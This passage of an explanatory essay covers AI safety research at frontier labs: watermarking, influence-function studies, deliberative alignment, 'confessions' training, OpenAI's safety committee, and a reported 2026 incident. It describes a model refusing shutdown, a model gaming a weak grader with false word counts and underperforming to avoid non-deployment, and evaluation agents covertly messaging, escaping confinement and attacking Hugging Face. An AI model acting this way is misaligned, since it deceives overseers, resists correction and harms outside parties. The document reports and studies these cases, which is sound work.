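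OpenAI released a watermark with the same weakness it had cited in 2024, once its rivals faced the same legal duty in the same market. It turned the watermark on by default only where the law required one. This suggests that fear of losing customers to rivals that didn't watermark their text had mattered more than the technical objections. OpenAI did address one of those objections by limiting the detector to approved researchers and professional organisations, so for now a suspicious teacher can't use it to accuse anyone.

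Google moved earlier, publishing a paper in October 2024, a few months after Aaronson's leave ended, on SynthID-Text, the text watermark it uses in Gemini. Axios traced the method to Aaronson's original proposal. Google's version draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament between them, using secret scores to decide each match. Anthropic based its watermark for Claude on SynthID, according to a Verge report quoted by Slashdot in *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

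In August 2026, the technology writer John Gruber angrily called Anthropic's plan a perversion of writing. He later explained in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026) that models choose words with some randomness because it makes the prose better. That is true, but a scheme like Aaronson's keeps the odds of each word the same, so a single answer should read no worse. The drawback is that someone who asks for several answers may find them too alike.

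Aaronson's exact rule turned up again on December 2, 2026, in a watermark from the French AI company Mistral. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes the rule as the Gumbel-max trick, which picks the token with the largest value of

ln p_i − ln(−ln r_i)

This always selects the same token as maximizing r_i^(1/p_i), as one can check by taking logarithms twice. To keep answers varied, Mistral holds many keys and secretly picks a set of them for each request. In its own tests, at a target of one false alarm per 1,000, the method caught 91–95% of watermarked 256-token responses and beat both SynthID-Text and OpenAI's textGrain. OpenAI's tests had earlier found that textGrain matched or beat SynthID.

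## Research that needed a company's models: Roger Grosse and Boaz Barak

Grosse and Barak worked on problems that required experiments on a company's models, whereas Aaronson could have designed his watermark in Austin and needed OpenAI only to deploy it. Grosse wanted to find out which training examples make a model behave as it does. Barak has worked on training models to follow a safety policy and to report when they have broken their instructions.

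A frontier lab can give its researchers training data, computing power and models it hasn't released, including early versions that behave badly. The researchers can also change how the company trains its products, so they can test a safety method on those products instead of on small models that imitate them.

Outsiders can use open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download and modify. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) for its OLMo models.

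### How influence functions work

A chatbot that asks its user not to shut it down might be repeating a line from a science fiction novel, or might have learned the idea from thousands of passages about people who want to live. Researchers could test a passage's influence by deleting it, retraining the model and comparing the replies, but retraining a large model even once is very expensive, and there are billions of passages to try.

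Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, took it to much larger models. The influence of a training passage z on an output f is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

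where θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It is easiest to read from right to left.

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the training example. L measures how badly the model predicts the passage, and the gradient gives the change in L for a small change in each parameter. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula starts with a minus sign.
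- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves over the whole training set. Where the curve is steep, the rest of the data pin the parameters down and one more example can't move them far. Where it is shallow, the same example moves them further.
- ∇f(θ) is the gradient of the output. Here f is whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability that the model gives to the reply about being shut down.

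The formula can be checked on a small case. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the training set is ten numbers with an average of 5, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from θ. Training gives θ = 5. If we then add the number 16, the gradient of its loss is 5 − 16 = −11, and the curvature is 1. The output of interest is θ itself, so its gradient is also 1, and the influence is 11. The new example has a tenth of the weight of the original set, so the formula predicts that θ will rise by 1.1 to 6.1, compared with the true new average of 6.

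For a language model, H is difficult to store and invert because it has a row and a column for every parameter. With 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries and take up more than five billion terabytes. Earlier researchers avoided writing the matrix out by using an iterative method, but it could take thousands of steps for each output they wanted to explain, and each step required at least as much computation as a gradient. The largest models anyone had studied with influence functions had about 300 million parameters.

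EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) makes the calculation feasible by assuming that the matrix has a simple structure.

1. Replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a close relative whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant along its diagonal so that it always has an inverse.
2. Treat the layers of the network as unrelated, which splits the giant matrix into one block per layer.
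3. Approximate each block by combining two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. The combination is called a Kronecker product. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have only a million each. Inverting them gives the inverse of the whole block.
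4. Take the directions that the small matrices pick out, and measure the curvature along each one again. This corrects part of the error from the Kronecker assumption.

Grosse and James Martens had introduced the uncorrected version of this method, K-FAC, in 2015 to train neural networks faster.

In the team's tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and at least ten times faster. But they still had to compute a gradient for every passage they considered. Doing this for the whole training set would have cost millions of dollars, as much as training the model, and they would have had to repeat it for each query. One shortcut was to consider only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This took little compute but missed passages related only in meaning. The other was to compress the query gradients until hundreds fitted in memory, so that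 many queries could share one pass through the data.

### What the 2023 study found

The team studied four of Anthropic's research models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about five billion tokens, which is a fraction of the training set.

Larger models drew more on passages related in meaning to the query. One query was a reply in which Anthropic's assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops in early America. For the largest model, they included a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks the crew why they can't stay, and a passage about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For a query about making paperclips, the smallest model's top passage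 was the word "paper" repeated, while the largest model drew mostly on articles about the dangers of powerful AI.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was probably imitating characters and descriptions from its training text when it played a rogue AI. They considered this only weak evidence against the more worrying possibility that it was planning, because if the model had learned to plan from many passages, no single passage would stand out.

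No single passage had much influence on the reply to any of the eight queries they charted. An influence of 1 would multiply the probability of the reply by about 2.7, and every passage fell below that. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

The strangest finding was that a passage's influence depended on word order. The team invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and wrote various training passages that expressed it. Passages that mentioned the office before the name strongly influenced the model's ability to complete the sentence. When the name came first, the influence was much weaker, and deleting the office from the passage made no further difference. Translation showed the same pattern. A passage of English sentences followed by their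 Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. When each pair was reversed, the influence was 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

These results depend on estimates from influence functions, which are known to predict the results of retraining neural networks poorly. One reason is that the formula assumes the loss has reached its minimum, but developers usually stop training before then. Grosse and colleagues therefore used the formula to estimate something narrower, namely how the finished model would shift if someone nudged it towards one more passage while penalising large changes. They checked EK-FAC's estimates of this shift on small networks and on an 810-million-parameter language model, but didn't test how well the shift reflects what happens in a full training run. They also studied the models before fine-tuning, the later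 stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so they could explain how a reply became possible but not why the assistant gave it.

Of the paper's 17 authors, Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, all from Toronto, share equal credit for the core research. Nelson Elhage is credited with the core infrastructure, and Anthropic supplied the models and the training text. So the mathematics came largely from a university group, and the company made it possible to apply that mathematics at this scale.

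### Grosse's later work

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on several tasks and found that it did poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse matrix and uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they objected that a change in a model's parameters needn't correspond to a change in its behaviour.

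Grosse returned to the approximation problem as last author of *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it with the older iterative method, which then needs only a few hundred steps. The researchers trained models on random halves of a dataset and measured how well ASTRA predicted the ranking of the results, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging its estimates over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. On one image network, the averaged version scored 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC.

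ASTRA was university research. It listed only academic affiliations, and the largest model tested was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Because GPT-2 is small, the researchers could fine-tune 1,000 copies of it to check their predictions, which nobody could do with a 52-billion-parameter model. This gave Grosse a stricter test of his method than he could run on Anthropic's models, though those let him study more interesting behaviour.

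In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), again with Grosse as last author and no company affiliation, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues addressed another weakness in the theory. Training twice on the same data gives two different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. They therefore tried to predict how a training example changes the range of models that might result. They found that influence functions emerge from this approach without the usual assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped.

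Grosse also co-wrote, with 12 others, *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, on using influence functions to value training data at the scale of large language models. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) lists it as a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Grosse describes training data attribution as the focus of his job at Anthropic. He also supervises newcomers to the field through MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety, on projects to improve these methods or apply them to puzzling behaviour. Schmidt Sciences describes a fellowship project that extends the subject to determining what a stage of training has changed in a model, and to finding or limiting the probability of rare behaviour, such as carrying out a malicious plan.

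### How far outsiders have got

Emergent misalignment, one of the topics Grosse offers his MATS students, is a good test of how much attribution research needs a company's models. It occurs when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice, and the model starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning on bad advice makes models misaligned. They worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and used open-weight models. After they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples and retraining made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least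 influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. A standard classifier of harmful text was much less useful for choosing which examples to remove. They repeated each filtering experiment with 12 training runs.

| Study | Largest language model | Training data examined | How the researchers checked the estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | 52 billion parameters | About 5 billion tokens of pretraining text | Nudging finished models of up to 810 million parameters |
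| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-2 | WikiText-2, a small public dataset | Fine-tuning 1,000 models |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2026 | 14 billion parameters | 5,900 examples of bad advice per topic | Retraining, with 12 runs per experiment |

Outsiders also have good tools. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used EK-FAC to study how models learn grammar, running it with Kronfluence, a public program for models of up to 8 billion parameters. In *Bergson* (2026), Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues released a free library with several newer methods. To compare methods, they ran 400 fine-tunings of GPT-2, and EK-FAC's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the true results. A method called MAGIC, which works backwards through every step of training, scored 0.98. But MAGIC needs the intermediate checkpoints, and only the final checkpoints of Llama and Qwen are public. Outsiders can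 therefore use it to study fine-tuning they do themselves, but not what those models learned before that.

Missing training text causes a similar problem. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced misaligned behaviour in four open-weight models to web pages about villains and domination, but had to search a substitute for the original pretraining text. Fine-tuning the models on these human-written pages did not make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The study concluded that the form of the text probably matters as well as the subject. It left open whether the pages had originally caused the misaligned behaviour, which could be tested by changing the pretraining data and training again.

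Outsiders can do more with a fully open model. *Probe based data attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, investigated a harmful behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire could compare the model before and after this stage because the checkpoints were public. It then reran the stage with 30,000 suspect examples removed or their labels swapped. This is close to what a lab could do with its own model.

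So a good deal of Grosse's research doesn't require a company. Even the 2023 study might have been possible elsewhere on a smaller scale, since EleutherAI had released a 20-billion-parameter model the year before, trained on a public dataset. But an outside group would have needed a lot of computing power and might have missed some of the best results, because sensible patterns for the more sophisticated behaviour appeared only in the largest model. Some methods are still limited to smaller scales. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026) reports a limit of about 3 billion parameters for the model and 50 million tokens for the text, roughly a hundredth of the text that Grosse's team scanned.

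Outsiders can't answer questions about a particular closed model, such as Claude, and findings from open models may be a poor guide to it. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them, and that the most influential examples differed between model families. Grosse's access didn't fully solve this problem in 2023, because he studied smaller models than the one behind the assistant whose replies he was trying to explain.

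### Deliberative alignment

Barak's work at OpenAI concerns how models are trained. In December 2024, Melody Guan, Manas Joglekar and colleagues introduced deliberative alignment, a safety training method for OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Earlier safety training had mostly shown models examples of good and bad answers, from which they had to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the safety policy and trains it to work out how the policy applies to each request.

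The training has two stages. In the first, a model with the relevant policy in its prompt generates reasoning and answers for a range of requests, so people don't have to write any of the example answers. A second model grades these examples against the policy, and the developers train on the best ones with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model has to learn its contents. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. A grader is given the policy and the answers but not the chain of thought, because rewarding safe-looking reasoning might teach the model to produce deceptive reasoning. OpenAI reported that the method made its models harder to trick into breaking the rules and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

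Barak is fifth of the 15 authors that the references list for *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a later study that traced unsafe behaviour to the underlying base model. The list doesn't follow the alphabetical order usual in theoretical computer science. In machine learning, the first few authors usually did most of the work and the last ones supervised it, so fifth place suggests that Barak made a real contribution but not a leading one. It doesn't show which part of the work was his.

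The method needs only a written policy, a reasoning model and a grader, so academics can apply it to an open-weight model. But they couldn't have used it on OpenAI's reasoning models or put the result into a product.

### Confessions

Barak had a more visible part in the next project. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to follow its answer with a separate report, which they called a confession, on whether it had done what it was supposed to do. Barak was sixth of the paper's seven authors but first on the follow-up post, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gives the fullest explanation of the reasoning behind the method.

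A confession lists the objectives a good answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and describes any uncertainties or conflicts. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a programming test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn a second one for reporting it. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the team added the confession step to a quarter of the model's training.

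Barak and colleagues compared probabilities to explain why a model that has fooled one grader might still confess honestly to a second. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is more likely to succeed. Suppose also that a false confession would trick the second grader half the time. An honest confession is then the better strategy if it convinces that grader more than half the time, and it often should, because it can point to the trick the model used.

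This resembles Aaronson's idea of having weak agents check strong ones. A grader may struggle to find every fault in a long program, but it can easily check one that somebody has pointed out. Barak, like Aaronson, came from complexity theory, so he may plausibly have shaped the argument, though the post has four authors.

The team tested the idea by training a model against a deliberately weak grader. The tasks required sentences of set lengths, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the grader became worse at detecting failures as training went on. The same grader judged the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one case the model wrote a letter from a chef with false word counts, then reported that it hadn't met the length requirement.

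The results on other behaviour were less dramatic. Joglekar and colleagues found that the model often confessed honestly when it had lied or left out a shortcut in its main answer, and that training improved this modestly. In a newer training run, Barak and colleagues found little change when the model had behaved well, because it had rarely accused itself falsely before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report a definite failure instead of saying it was unsure. But in one test, the model could deliberately score below 50% to avoid a threat that it would not be deployed, and it seemed to confess to this less often after training. Most of these apparent lapses turned out to be cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

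Confessions also have limits that more training may not remove. They come after the misbehaviour, so they don't prevent it. They are less reliable when the model failed because it was confused, since it may not detect the error. The model may also report accurately on every objective on its list and miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In many tests by Barak's team, a monitor, which is a separate system that looks for signs of trouble, did worse with confessions than with the model's chain of thought. Those tests mostly measured whether a hint had swayed the model, which isn't quite what confessions are for. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) described the method as an early proof of concept.

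A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, made a stronger objection in a discussion titled *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*. A grader can easily check a confession that admits a specific fault, but checking a report that everything is fine is as hard as checking the original work. The commenter expected confessions to help with today's models and early advanced ones, but not with systems that can predict which lies they will get away with. The objection seems right to me as applied to the argument from probabilities, which assumes that an honest confession is easier to verify than a lie is to pass off.

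 Barak's team did make that assumption openly, and tested it on tasks where the fault was easy to point out.

Researchers without a frontier model can study much of this. At about the same time, Li and colleagues trained models to report hidden objectives. Anyone with an open-weight model and a grader could repeat the word-count experiment. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) examined a similar reporting behaviour under controlled conditions and found that it was unstable under reinforcement learning. The study did not address how often this happens in deployed systems.

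That instability matters because Barak's team hopes to add confessions to all the reinforcement learning OpenAI uses to build its products, and to scale them up as the rest of the training grows. They could do this because the confession grader doesn't need to know the right answer to a task. An academic group can test whether the method works on a small model, but only OpenAI can find out whether it still works in OpenAI's own training.

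## What the chair of OpenAI's safety committee can do

Unlike Aaronson, who had no vote on whether OpenAI released his watermark, Kolter has a say over whether the company releases a model, because he chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. Most of what outsiders know about his powers comes from agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when it wanted both states to let its recapitalization go ahead.

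### The committee before the recapitalization

OpenAI's board formed the committee on May 28, 2024. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, noted that this was less than ten days after the company had dissolved the Superalignment team. Four directors led the committee, including Altman and the board's chairman, Bret Taylor. Five senior employees also sat on it, among them Madry and Pachocki (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. It began with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, so Altman was helping to review a company he ran, and Madry, who led Preparedness at the time, was helping to review his own team's work.

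Kolter joined the board in August. In September OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body and named him chair (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman left the committee, apparently to settle concerns about conflicts of interest (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, 2024).

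The committee also gained the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But it was to oversee launches "along with the full board", so it wasn't clear whether the committee's four members could stop a launch that the other directors wanted. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the power to delay as the committee's own.

### California's terms

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The company dropped that idea under pressure from the two attorneys general and then negotiated for months over what control would mean. The safety paragraphs of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) give Kolter's committee most of its known powers.

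Paragraph 8 says the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests, which directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance against its mission. If delaying a model would cost OpenAI a billion dollars in sales, its directors aren't supposed to count that as a reason to release it.

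This rule is hard to apply because a director could argue that the sales would pay for research the mission needs. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the mission and commercial success as advancing together. The Foundation also has a financial interest, since it held 26% of the company after the recapitalization and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, worried that this would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed and could bias the committee's decisions. The group still considered the mission-only rule critical, and regretted that it didn't clearly cover other subjects, such as lobbying.

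The committee belongs to the Foundation, but a separate corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, builds and releases the models. In paragraph 9 of the memorandum, the two therefore agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This is stronger than a right to object, because the company needs the committee's approval before it acts. But the memorandum ties this right to the committee's practice before the recapitalization, so it may have added little. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed the powers his committee already had.

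Under paragraph 11, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. This matters because OpenAI's thresholds cover only extreme harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that worsened some users' depression would not exceed those thresholds. Kolter told O'Brien that he counted effects on mental health as a safety issue, along with cyberattacks, bioweapons and the security of a model's parameters.

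These powers belong to the committee, so Kolter presumably can't halt a release alone. Paragraph 10 names him as the first chair after the recapitalization and keeps the chair off the company's board. As chair, he may attend all meetings of that board and its committees as a non-voting observer, and he receives whatever information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety. Because he isn't a director, shareholders' power to remove directors doesn't apply to him. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of them in any twelve months.

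The other three members did sit on the company's board when the agreement took effect. As Foundation directors they owe their loyalty to the mission, but as company directors they must also consider shareholders' interests, except on safety and security matters. They must take annual training on keeping these duties separate. To reduce the overlap, paragraph 14 requires that within a year a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano has since filled that seat.

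Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This could let the committee order its own tests. But the full board makes that decision, and in October 2025 Kolter was the only one of its eight directors without a seat on the company's board. The memorandum also doesn't set aside any staff or money for the committee.

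California can enforce all this in San Francisco's Superior Court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. The attorney general also receives the approval contract and must get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. However, the state relied on OpenAI's account of the facts when it signed. The state also secured regular meetings on mission and strategy, but these are with senior company staff and a different board committee, so Kolter's committee doesn't have to attend.

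### Delaware's terms

Delaware reviewed the deal because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists almost the same terms as California's on the mission-only rule, the power to halt a release and the chair's access to meetings.

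That announcement doesn't mention the contractual approval right, but Delaware may still have obtained one. A later report from Not For Private Gain (2026) matches California's paragraph 9 to paragraph 7 of Delaware's formal statement.

California and Delaware describe the second independent director slightly differently. California's memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, while Delaware's announcement only requires two directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board. Christiano, a newcomer, clearly meets Delaware's requirement. Delaware also asked for advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", a broader phrase than California's.

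### A hypothetical release

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at planning laboratory work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the release process. The framework predates the recapitalization, but in May OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September its *Safety overview* (2026) applied it to GPT-6 Astra. Under the 2025 version, the release would go roughly like this.

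1. Staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities. They are supposed to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. The committee relies on them to choose good tests and to try hard enough. OpenAI itself treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.
2. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders. The model scores slightly below the level suggesting that it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The group can accept this and recommend no further action, or ask for a deeper study, perhaps with outside experts. The committee relies on the report to include anything odd about the tests, and on the group to be suspicious of a near miss.
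3. The group asks for the study and concludes that the model has crossed the threshold after all. Staff then write a Safeguards Report on how someone could misuse the model, what would stop them, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. Here the committee relies on the company's stress tests. Outsiders test the safeguards only if the company thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available.
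4. The group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and may reject the recommendation. The committee relies on the company to tell it about any disagreement.
5. Company leaders brief the committee, which also has regular contact with the safety and security teams. It can let the release go ahead, ask for more data, require stronger safeguards or halt the release. It still relies mostly on the company's evidence, although Kolter can compare the briefing with what the company's board has received.
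6. If the model goes out, the company monitors it and reports back. Suppose users find a way around the safeguards a month later. The committee would rely on the company to notice, and the memorandum doesn't specifically mention withdrawing a model that is already on sale.

Kolter's research on bypassing safeguards is useful at the fifth step. He would know to ask whether OpenAI's testers had run an automated search for ways around the safeguards, and for how long. A director without that background might accept a high refusal rate as proof that the safeguards work. But Kolter's expertise would not help him discover an incident that staff had left out of the report.

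His right to the company board's information doesn't fully solve this, because it covers only what managers share with that board. The committee could use the Foundation's access to models and employees to investigate for itself, but it would need staff to do so. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that part-time directors couldn't oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time help. Its September 2026 report found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone for this work.

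The committee can also be stricter than the framework. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI relax its own under certain conditions, such as publicly admitting that it has done so. Kolter's committee could still refuse to approve OpenAI's release. It also has some influence over the rules, since OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve the framework for judging launches.

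### What OpenAI hasn't published

The contract behind the approval right isn't public. The board resolution of September 15, 2024, which set out the committee's authority, isn't public either, though the California memorandum quotes part of it. Outsiders therefore don't know how many members must agree to stop a release, whether the full board can overrule them, or what happens if the company goes ahead without approval.

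They also don't know what counts as "safety and security". Suppose managers cut a model's testing from six weeks to two to launch before a competitor. The committee could reasonably call that a safety decision, and the managers could call it scheduling. Not For Private Gain (2025) read paragraph 8 as covering everything the committee does as a committee. That reading would help Kolter once he had taken up an issue, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to bring the issue to him. In 2026 the group was still asking whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

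Training and internal use raise a similar problem. Paragraph 9 refers to developing models as well as deploying them, so the approval right may extend to a dangerous training run. But paragraph 11 mentions only stopping a release, and a model can do damage before then if employees are already using it.

The rules for removing the chair may matter most. In Emerson's terms, OpenAI depends on the committee's approval only while it can't easily get that approval from someone else. The memorandum made Kolter chair when the recapitalization took effect, but it doesn't give him a fixed term or specify who can replace him. Boards usually choose their committees' chairs. If a simple majority of the Foundation's board can do so, the directors who also run the company's board could replace a chair they found too strict.

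The chair can't sit on the company's board, and in October 2025 Kolter was the only director who met that condition. Replacing him would have required another director to give up a company seat or someone to join from outside. Christiano's arrival has since added a second eligible director, though he would be an odd choice for anyone who wanted a more lenient chair. California's right to notice of changes in the committee's authority doesn't clearly cover a change of chair, though Delaware's broader wording might.

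### How this differs from a staff job

An OpenAI researcher who thinks a model is unsafe can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though the company may withhold very sensitive details. Any employee can also report a suspected breach of the framework, and the company promises to investigate. Neither step obliges the leadership to wait. A researcher who loses the argument can keep working or resign, as Leike did. Kolter's committee, however, can withhold approval, and its members can stay in their seats. Management also cannot reassign Kolter as it did Madry, two months after Madry joined the original committee.

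Researchers know more about the models than Kolter does. They can see a strange result while a model is still training, discuss it with the colleague who built the test, and run another version the same afternoon. Kolter may first hear of the result in a briefing weeks later, if the people preparing the briefing think it matters.

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Days earlier a critic named Weissman, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), had called the nonprofit's control illusory because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The complaint was fair given what the public could see, but the committee didn't publish its decisions, so the lack of public evidence was weak evidence about what it had done. Kolter testified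 in court about delayed releases in May 2026.

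## What the committee has done: delayed releases, the Hugging Face incident and Astra

Kolter had declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, but he answered the question in court six months later, on May 12, 2026. He was testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk brought over OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit into a business. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and three colleagues quoted the transcript in a September 2026 report for Not For Private Gain. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for information or more data before its final review had delayed models many other times. He said the company hadn't pushed back.

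The committee formally delayed releases twice in its first twenty months as an independent body, and informally delayed them an unknown number of times. This is evidence against the charge that the nonprofit's control is illusory. But the quoted testimony doesn't identify the models, the risks or the length of the delays, so a delay could mean a three-day wait for a missing test result or two months of work on better safeguards.

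The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could tolerate. Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, as he had with O'Brien, although California's terms let the committee require them. That power won't be tested as long as the company agrees to every request.

Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that Kolter also said about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, and that his committee oversees their work. He said they were in groups responsible for guardrails and testing, the Preparedness Framework, alignment, the model spec and investigations. OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, but he said other teams were doing some of their research.

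### The Hugging Face incident

Two months later OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were experimental, so the power to halt releases wouldn't have stopped them. OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities by running them as agents, which work through long tasks without a person directing each step. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment and have no contact with each other.

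The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures, as Not For Private Gain collected them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May 12 | Agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board by this date. An OpenAI team noticed the board in May but didn't understand its significance. |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it wasn't required. |
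| July 4 | The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI's repairs wiped the message board, apparently by accident. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. Around this time the agents found another way to communicate. |
| A weekend in July | The agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. |
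| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them later joined the attack. They carried out more than 17,000 actions, stole some of Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied several of its private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems.

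OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and each time the testing continued or soon restarted. The company has monitors that check a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour, but it acknowledged that they didn't run on these evaluations. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company maintains that it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

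Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organisations' systems during testing, after someone mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's case the most serious because its models had broken out of their confinement and coordinated with each other on a large scale. OpenAI described the incident as a potential "warning shot" about loss of control.

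It isn't public whether Kolter's committee knew anything beforehand. Its formal job includes overseeing safety practices during model development, so the message board and the June 27 decision were within its remit. But responders who thought the test could safely continue may have seen no reason to tell the company's board.

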